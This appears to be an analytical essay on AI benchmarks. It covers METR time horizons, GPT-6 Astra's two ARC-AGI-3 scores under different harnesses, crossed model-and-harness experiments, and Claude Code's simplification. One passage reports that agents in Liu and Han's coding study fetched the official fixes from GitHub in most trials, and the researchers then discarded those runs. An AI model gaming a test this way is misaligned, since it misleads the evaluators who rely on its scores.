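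In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tries to quantify the difference by comparing horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside their own companies. For September 2026, the projected horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

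Naam's projection looks too high. METR's best measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and horizons at 80% success are much shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Applying that ratio to 27 hours gives about 5 hours, which would cut the gap with OpenAI's figure from 133-fold to about 25-fold. Real office tasks also depend on background that METR deliberately removes, and some may be impossible for anyone. Even so, a 25-fold gap is large enough that "27 hours" should not be read as a description of what AI can do in an ordinary job.

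However, models can be weak at a kind of task and still be improving at it. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, but the trends over time were similarly exponential. Kinniment and colleagues also saw improvement on the tasks that were hard to score. Naam's better argument is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from benchmarks implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but a slowdown in this internal measure could be under way without showing on METR's chart.

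### What a plateau would look like

If capability stopped rising, new frontier models would not beat their predecessors on tasks that both still often fail. This comparison only requires ranking the models, so Lewis's objection to the units doesn't apply. Time horizons would stop growing on a task set that still had many unsolved problems, ECI scores would cluster together across several developers, and a repeat of METR's pilot with two successive models would find no hours saved.

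If progress stopped completely, it would be clear within a year, because horizons now grow about tenfold a year and METR's error bars have usually been a factor of two in each direction. A slowdown would take longer to detect. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 7, horizons would grow 1.8-fold over the next six months instead of 3.2-fold, and the error bars could easily hide that difference. After a year, horizons would be about a third as long as they would have been at the current rate. They would still be growing more than threefold a year, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025.

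None of these signs had appeared on checkable tasks by November 2026. The record is too short to tell whether they have appeared in work that depends on judgement. To distinguish slow progress from no progress in that work, METR would have to give the same kinds of assignment to several more generations of models and have people grade the results each time.

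## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

METR tests agents, so its time horizons reflect both the model and the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of small video games, offers a way to separate their effects, because the same model has official scores in two harnesses. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other. Some people take the gap as proof that the harness has become the main source of ability. Others think it shows that a bad harness had been hiding what the model could do.

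### How the games and the scoring work

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, launched the test in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few buttons and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must discover both by experiment. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and reserves another 55 for its annual competition.

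ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of about ten panelists from the public finished it on their first attempt. But players finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to the game-by-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games, so a score of 100% is far above a typical person's.

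The score depends on how few moves a model needs. If the median human tester completes a level in h moves and the model takes a moves, the level earns

S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels earn nothing, and no game can earn more than 100% overall. Only moves count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points. A total of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more moves than a person, or that it played efficiently but left many games unfinished.

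At launch, the best official score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize gave the models no tools and a short generic prompt because it wanted to exclude harnesses designed for these games. It had already seen that the effect of such harnesses could vary widely between games. Researchers at Duke University built one with access to only three of the public games. Among the games they had not seen, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one and left it at 0% on another.

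### The two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in mid-2026, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the official harness. Before each move, the model wrote private reasoning about how the game might work and what to try. The harness deleted that reasoning after the move and kept only the record of play and brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

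That limit is tight for this test. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 boards. One level of a public game takes roughly 50 moves, so the model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed both behaviours with settings in its API, the interface through which developers' software sends requests to a model. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction, which Codex also uses, summarises old history instead of deleting it. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, not how much each contributed.

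Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but allowed general settings that every API customer can use. These settings differ between companies, which he called "a potential parity issue" but considered acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

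### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize therefore ran Astra both ways when OpenAI released it. The "standard harness", which is the same for every company's models, carries forward any notes the model writes but not its private reasoning. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's policy is to leave tools such as web search and code execution off unless it states otherwise, so the adapter differs from a harness that lets a model write programs to solve the games.

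ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |

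The better results cost less because Astra needed fewer moves and less reasoning to reach them. Each move requires another paid query over the accumulated history. In the standard harness, Astra also had to reconstruct its plans from its notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on games both harnesses solved at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast. Raising the effort setting also lowered the cost, because Astra reasoned more about each move and then made fewer of them.

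There were 167 such pairs of game and effort setting, out of a total of 275 to 330 (55 games at five or six settings each). Astra solved nearly every pair with the adapter, so it must have left roughly 40% to 50% unfinished with the standard harness. The standard harness's lower scores therefore reflect many games that Astra never completed, as well as extra moves in those it did.

The harness effect depends heavily on the effort setting. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort, which is the figure usually cited, and 60 points at medium effort. In the standard harness, more thinking on each turn partly makes up for the earlier thinking that the harness discards. In the adapter, effort hardly matters, and TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to none. That result casts doubt on the idea that retained reasoning explains most of the gap, because a model that writes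 little or no private reasoning has little to retain. Keeping a usable record of the game may matter more.

ARC Prize runs each setting once, so differences of about a point within the adapter column mean little. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% score, though a draft it had sent to journalists gave 98.6%. Many reports, including TNW's, made a worse mistake by comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

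### How much newer models added

Scores rose greatly within eight months, even in the standard harness. The table combines the launch results with ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and, for November, Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two newest models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or standard-harness score |
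|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The test changed during this period. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April the human baseline moved from the second-best player on each level to the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point. In June it rewrote the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. The original prompt already said that the model's whole reply would be available on the next turn, so the new wording drew attention to an existing feature. Budgets also grew. ARC Prize's stated limit in June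 was $10,000 per run, and each of the Astra runs in the table above cost more.

These changes can't explain most of the rise. The new scoring and the new prompt were in place before Opus 5 and Astra arrived. If the harness had become more generous, weaker models would have benefited too, yet ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% in November. Some smaller change to the standard harness may have helped the strongest models, but most of the improvement came from the models themselves.

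It is less certain that the models improved at unfamiliar problems in general. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump, and targeted data and RL are plausible causes. Keeping the test games secret stops developers from training on them, but not from training on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with the two earlier versions of its test. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Astra's gains elsewhere were also uneven. On Artificial Analysis's general index at the time, it scored 61, the same as the model it replaced.

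Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added 55 points. Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra at maximum effort, so on these figures the model made the bigger difference. The comparison is rough because Sol's 25 points come from the public games and the other figures from the semi-private ones. (ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier, but its current policy describes them as harder.) The adapter scores are also so close to 100% that the harness effect must shrink as standard scores rise. GPT-6.2 Astra's best score is 100%, which leaves a gap of 30 points.

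### Added ability or revealed ability

For a customer, the harness effect is real. A developer who connects Astra to a product without the two features gets an agent with the same weights that finishes fewer games and costs more to run. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how good the model "really" is, because nobody can use a model without some software around it, and better software produced a better system.

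But the adapter contributes very little of its own. It contains no game rules, search strategy or extra tools, and on each turn it supplies the model's own earlier work, in full or in summary. A chess player who had to forget every plan after each move would play badly, and we would not credit the player's skill to whoever lifted that restriction. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness tests them in conditions they were not trained for.

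The second reading fits this case better. The choice between the two depends on whether the harness supplies something the model could not have produced, such as a handcrafted strategy for a type of puzzle or the results of code that searches through thousands of positions. Retained reasoning and compaction mostly stop useful work from being lost. Their value depends on how good that work was, so a weaker model with the same adapter would get back weaker notes. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board.

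The 62.7% score is still valid. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide what to write down for later, which is a skill that newer models seem to have. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the harnesses measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing companies under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what people get in ChatGPT or Codex.

If the second reading is right and the harness cut Sol's score on the public games by two thirds, it may well have hidden some of the March 2026 models' ability too. The rise from under 1% to 79% would then overstate how suddenly models learned to play, though there is no reason to think the March models could have come anywhere near 99%.

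### What this means for independent harness makers

The adapter consists of a few features that OpenAI documents and offers to every API customer. A startup whose product only managed Astra's memory would be competing with a setting in OpenAI's own API. These 36 points are therefore poor evidence that the value lies with independent harness makers, even if the harness accounts for all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from outside researchers would move into the model companies' own harnesses and then into the models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into o1.

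Independent harnesses have still produced scores as high. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that ran Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. The harness saved every board and move in a log file and let the model search the log and write programs. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games. The method the harness was based on had used between a sixth and a fourth as many billed tokens as two specialised harnesses with similar scores, WorldModeler and *Schema* (2026). Strands Agents also cites a 100% score by a harness from Nvidia. Unlike the adapter, such harnesses add to what the model can do, because a program can track a board and test a long sequence of moves more reliably than a model writing text.

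These results come from the public games, which harness designers can study in advance. ARC Prize refuses to put public scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. Even if the scores are taken at face value, they suggest that a harness would be hard to charge for, since several reach almost the same result and the code for one of them is free. Adding more machinery to a harness doesn't always help much. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that a harness scored 59.4% on the public games, and 63.5% in a second run that gave the model a map and a description of the scene. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be chance. ARC Prize (2026) noted that one of the entries that won a prize midway through its 2026 competition had done best with all its extra machinery turned off.

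The strongest evidence for independent developers comes from the end of that competition, which used games that no entrant had seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. The same team had won a preview of the contest in August 2025 with 12.58%. The winning systems had to run offline, so they could not use Astra or Claude, yet Tufa Labs scored higher than Astra had in the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games. Entrants could train models for this kind of game as well as build software around them, so the result shows how far specialists can get with smaller models on one narrow task, but not how much of the score came from the harness.

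## Two experiments that crossed models with harnesses

Much of the evidence that harnesses matter comes from before-and-after tests, in which a developer keeps the same model, changes the harness and reports the gain. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, raised one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5%. It used a new prompt, extra software between the model and its tools, and automatic checks. The programmer Can Bölük changed how models edit code and reported a roughly tenfold improvement.

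The size of such a gain depends on the starting point, which the developer chooses. A tenfold improvement is possible only if the old harness scored 10% or less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% on a coding test with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. A developer who used the minimal version as the baseline could advertise a gain of 54 points.

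A before-and-after test of a harness also doesn't show how much a better model would have helped. LangChain's gain of 13.7 points is about twelve of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The harness mattered more than the model only if a newer model in the old harness would have solved fewer than twelve additional tasks. LangChain's harness scored lower with another model, but that could be because the harness suited that model badly or because the model was weaker. Distinguishing between these explanations requires scores for both models in both harnesses.

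### How a crossed experiment divides the credit

A crossed experiment runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. Three models and three harnesses give nine scores, and each score splits into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average across all the harnesses lies above or below the overall average. The harness effect is how far a harness's average across all the models lies above or below it. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects, and it reflects that a harness suits some models better than others. Squaring each effect and averaging over the nine scores gives the variance due to the model, the harness and the interaction, which add up to the total variance.

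Zhang and colleagues use a related pair of measures. Harness variance, HV, is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses, averaged over the models. Model variance, MV, is the variance of the scores within one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang and colleagues proved in their medical study that the interaction enters both:

HV = harness part + interaction part

MV = model part + interaction part

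HV/MV is therefore above 1 exactly when the harness part is larger than the model part. A large interaction moves the ratio towards 1, so the ratio can be close to 1 even when the two parts are very different in size.

### Three similar models in three versions of one harness

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested each model with three versions of a harness they had built, using 100 tasks from the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. The minimal version kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one summarised old steps, gave shorter descriptions of the tools and retried after failures. The full one also checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

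| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

GLM-5.1's three scores average 58.2%. They are 5.7 points below, 1.7 points below and 7.3 points above that average, and the squares of these distances average 29.6. Averaging that with the figures for the other two models gives an HV of 18.48. The same calculation down the columns gives an MV of 2.37, so HV is 7.8 times MV.

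Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, among models of comparable ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere. They also compare pairs of models across two harnesses, find that the models swap rank in six of nine comparisons, and take this as evidence that model and harness interact. Ordering the models at random in each harness would produce four or five swaps on average.

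### Three open-weight models in three public harnesses

In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, published a study with the opposite result. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an existing coding benchmark, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three public harnesses. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

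| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of model explained 2.65% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the harness explained 0.29%, and the interaction between the two explained 0.36%. GLM-5.3's scores differed by about a point at most across harnesses. The largest gap was Inkling's, at 7.5 points between Pi and OpenCode. That gap is mostly an interaction effect, because the other two models did about as well in Pi as in the other harnesses.

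All three percentages look tiny because they describe single attempts, which either pass or fail. Some tasks are much harder than others, which accounted for 32% of the variance, and the remaining 65% was variation between attempts that none of these factors explained. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of both. Zhang and colleagues worked with averages from the start, so a fair comparison needs the same calculation for both score tables:

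| Share of variance among the nine average scores | Model | Harness | Interaction | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.9% | 87.6% | 9.5% | 7.8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 79.9% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 0.22 |

The two experiments' results still differ by a factor of about 35 on a common scale, so the difference must come from what each team tested.

### Why the answers differ

The choice of models explains much of the difference between the two results. Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). Such models will usually differ little in a new test, which keeps MV small. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which was several points weaker than their other two models. Without Inkling, HV/MV in their table rises from 0.22 to about 0.8, and the model and the harness matter almost equally.

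The ratio changes even more on the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues set aside as especially hard, from 0.13 with all three models to 1.6 without Inkling. The second figure is mostly noise because there are so few tasks, but the same experiment can evidently support either conclusion, depending on which models are included.

The two experiments also used different kinds of harness. Dan and colleagues compared three finished products, which their makers had presumably tuned to work well. Zhang and colleagues started from a version without several common safeguards and added features that they expected to help. But a simple harness isn't necessarily bad. Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management, scored within 0.2 points of Claude Code on average across four models and 445 tasks.

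Zhang and colleagues limited every run to 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply, which probably hurt the minimal version. In their logs, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. Fifty steps is a tight limit for difficult tasks. Liu and Han report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The better versions therefore did better partly because they wasted fewer steps, and higher limits might have narrowed the gap.

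The scores also suggest that the limits held the models back. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model small enough for their own hardware, on almost the entire benchmark, and it solved 63% to 68% of the tasks in three ordinary harnesses. GPT-5.4, a frontier model, reached 63.5% in the best of Zhang's harnesses. The task samples differ, but both reflect the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems.

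A ceiling on scores distorted the other experiment. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored about 96% or 97%, so even a perfect harness could have added only a few points, and their scores had little room to vary. Inkling, a weaker model, could still score well below them, which raised the share of the variation attributed to the model.

Chance is also a problem, especially for the 7.8. An average over two runs of 100 tasks has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, which it would reach if every attempt were a coin toss. The actual error is smaller because agents solve some tasks every time and others never. The two runs behind each of Zhang's scores never differed by more than one point, which is unusually close. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, a rerun changed the outcome of 6–8% of tasks. At that rate, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three points.

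Reruns can't show what would have happened with a different 100 tasks. If two models get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points (the square root of 20). Within each harness, Zhang's best and worst models were 2.5 to 5 points apart, so all three could be equally good. The gain from the minimal to the full harness was 8.5 to 13 points and averaged 10 over the three models, which is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment is good evidence that the three harnesses differed, but little evidence of how much the choice of model mattered. Because the model effect might be close to zero, a ratio that divides by it could take almost any value.

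HV/MV measures the spread of the models and harnesses that a team happened to pick, so it can't show how much either matters in general. Similarly, someone who tested three equally good drivers in a racing car, a family car and a tractor would conclude that only the vehicle matters, but if they tested a champion and two learners in three similar cars, they would conclude that only the driver does.

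Zhang and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They restrict their claim to comparable models and concede that people usually judge comparability by leaderboards, which the choice of harness has already distorted. They also recommend that anyone who publishes an agent's score should describe the harness, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the ratio.

### Other crossed studies

Five more experiments cover enough models and harnesses to check this explanation. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing files. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hours to make working programs faster or better, and tried four models in three harnesses on 25 of these tasks. The table below includes these two experiments, the medical study, and Liu and Han's coding study. The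 fifth experiment comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models in several harnesses.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 coding | 7.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 × 3 | 25 optimisation | about 2 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 general work | 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107 medical, in four groups | 0.18 to 0.64 |
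| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 coding | 0.22 |
| Liu and Han | 4 × 3 | 445 coding | about 0.06 |

(Only the first and fourth ratios are the teams' own. The rest follow from their published scores.)

The study with the widest range of models has the lowest ratio. Liu and Han's four models averaged from about 69% for the small Qwen model to 94% for Claude Opus 5.5, and no change of harness could make up a difference that large. In Yao and colleagues' table, dropping the two weakest models raises the ratio from 0.55 to 0.96. In the medical study, Wang and colleagues found that changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness in all four groups of tasks. When they kept only their three main models, the ratio for searching long patient histories rose to 1.45.

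Zhang and colleagues quote coding scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for two models in two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Changing the harness moved the score by 34 points for both models, and changing the model moved it by 22 points in both harnesses. The harness therefore explained 2.4 times as much of the variance as the model, with no interaction between the two. But Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to show how large harness effects can be, so they are not a fair sample. The comparison also tests a specialised harness against a general-purpose one on the kind of work the specialised one was built for.

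A harness can also do so much of a task that the model makes little difference to the score. Zhang (a different Zhang), Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a data-collection test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The test's harness handled retries, duplicates and submission by itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The team then made the models responsible for those steps and marked the results against the correct data. Eight models that had looked alike now scored from 0 to 0.974.

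Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most other comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Swapping the model changed 26%. Two harnesses could still have different strengths that cancel out in the total, so Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably won. In paired runs with two Qwen models, 5 contested tasks had the same winning harness both times and 7 had different winners, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, 10 of 15 contested tasks had the same winning model both times.

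That control casts doubt on many published gains. According to Liu and Han, an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. In one of their runs on 445 tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over two runs the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

Internet access can also distort a comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials, so the team discarded those runs and blocked the agents' web access. Otherwise, a harness with a good search tool could appear to make models better at programming.

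### Where the harness decides the result

In many cases where the harness made a large difference, the agent failed to finish. Wang and colleagues separated failures to answer from wrong answers on calculation and record-search tasks. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on the questions that every harness answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions that agents answered differed by up to 0.54. Some runs hit the time limit, and some agents reached an answer but never wrote it to the required file.

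Liu and Han traced one of their largest gaps to a similar cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on 445 tasks. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a reply is cut off at the maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit seemed to recover some tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, the largest lead in the study, so the best harness depended on the model.

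Lack of space in the context window also has large effects. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Sydney Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness with a window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 of 169 coding tasks with the full history in order, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work. At the models' normal window sizes, however, Wang and colleagues found that harnesses summarised the history in only 2–5% of runs. They then built a test harness with a smaller context allowance and turned summaries off. On browser tasks, Qwen3.6 overflowed the allowance in 67 of 72 runs, and its score fell by 0.39. Summaries therefore made little difference at normal window sizes but a large one when space was short. The ARC-AGI-3 gap fits this pattern, since the standard harness there deleted reasoning that Astra still needed.

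Small models depend most on outside control. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that fit on a laptop. The harness checks the files and rejects a model's claim to be finished if the checks fail. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in this harness and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. In the rivals, 53 of 54 runs with that model stopped within two minutes, although they were allowed at least ninety. Wang and Huang were testing their own product, and no other team has repeated the comparison yet, but the early stops make such a large gap easier to believe.

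Persistence also explains the optimisation results. Xu and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in the pi-mono harness and 0.64 in mini-SWE-agent, to which they had added a prompt telling the agent not to submit early and to keep optimising. An attempt cost $0.40 in pi-mono and $2.05 in mini-SWE-agent, so extra inference compute accounted for much of the gain. GPT-5.4, however, did best in pi-mono, scoring 0.50.

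As with LangChain, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. In the default harness, Kimi K2.6 averaged about 0.50 on the same 25 tasks, so the persistent prompt and harness added 0.14 to an ordinary setup, not 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.74 in the default harness, so replacing Kimi with it would have added 0.24, more than the best harness in the study did.

The harness may matter more on harder tasks. Terminal commands alone are often enough for a short repair, but *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that on two newer, more complex software tests, only the most recent models benefited from switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode. On other tasks the benefit shrank as models improved, so it is unclear whether harness gains last.

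### Similar scores at different prices

Harnesses differ more consistently in token use than in score. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with scores within two points of each other. But GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fortyfold difference in token use between harnesses, while the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 points.

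Costs usually differ less between harnesses than token counts do, because model companies charge much less for the earlier conversation that a harness resends at every step. Liu and Han priced each run with this discount and found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while OpenCode sent 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent sent 800. Some models took many more steps in the lightest harness, so it was not always the cheapest.

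More expensive harnesses often performed no better. Yao and colleagues found that running GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness called Nanobot cost almost three times as much as running it in OpenClaw, and fully completed fewer tasks. They also chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested on other tasks whether this worked better than using one harness for every model. It changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points and raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.5 percentage points. A customer who already has a competent harness can therefore expect switching to modestly increase the share of tasks completed, and sometimes to cut costs substantially.

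## Claude Code and the parts of a harness that newer models replace

A crossed experiment compares products at one moment, so it can't show how long a good harness keeps its advantage. Claude Code's history offers some evidence. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the company's engineers have since described which parts of it and related harnesses they removed as models improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the general reason: a harness rests on assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and those assumptions go out of date.

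### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs early as its context window filled, which they called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so they added context resets, in which the harness stopped the agent, cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a file describing the work so far and the next steps. Each reset took extra time and tokens. When the engineers ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, it did not finish early, and ordinary compaction was enough. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

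In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a more elaborate harness that builds whole applications from a short request. A planner agent expanded the request into a specification, a generator agent wrote the code one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator agent clicked through the running program and reported faults. When Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 alone for a program for making retro video games, the characters in the resulting game did not respond to the controls. With the full harness, the characters did respond, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

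Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse without showing which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing them one at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints because the new model could code coherently for over two hours without them, but kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built fewer features. Rajasekaran also kept the evaluator, but had it test the program at the end of the run instead of after each sprint. The evaluator had become a needless expense on jobs that Opus 4.6 could handle alone, but on harder jobs it still caught serious gaps, such as a music program's record button that captured no sound.

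These are one engineer's judgements from a few runs, and the model changed while the harness was changing, so they are better evidence of why Anthropic made its decisions than of how much each part of the harness helped.

Claude Code changed in similar ways. The table draws on Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) and Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), a July interview with two members of the team.

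| Part of Claude Code | Original purpose | What Anthropic did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list, with a reminder every five turns | Early models lost track of their work | Replaced it with a shared task list | Newer models stuck too rigidly to the list, and several agents needed to share it |
| Searchable index of the user's code | The harness picked relevant passages for the model | Replaced it with a search tool, and later with the command line | Newer models could find the code themselves |
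| Examples and strict rules in the standing instructions | Early models needed the guidance | Cut the instructions by 80% for the newest models | They restricted newer models and sometimes conflicted with users' requests |
| File-editing tool | It shows each change to the user for approval | Kept it | New users like the display |
| Tool for asking the user questions | Plain-text questions took too long to answer | Kept it, after two failed designs | The model uses it reliably |
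| User approval of risky actions | It prevents harmful actions | Let a second model do the approving | Long jobs can't wait for a person at every step |

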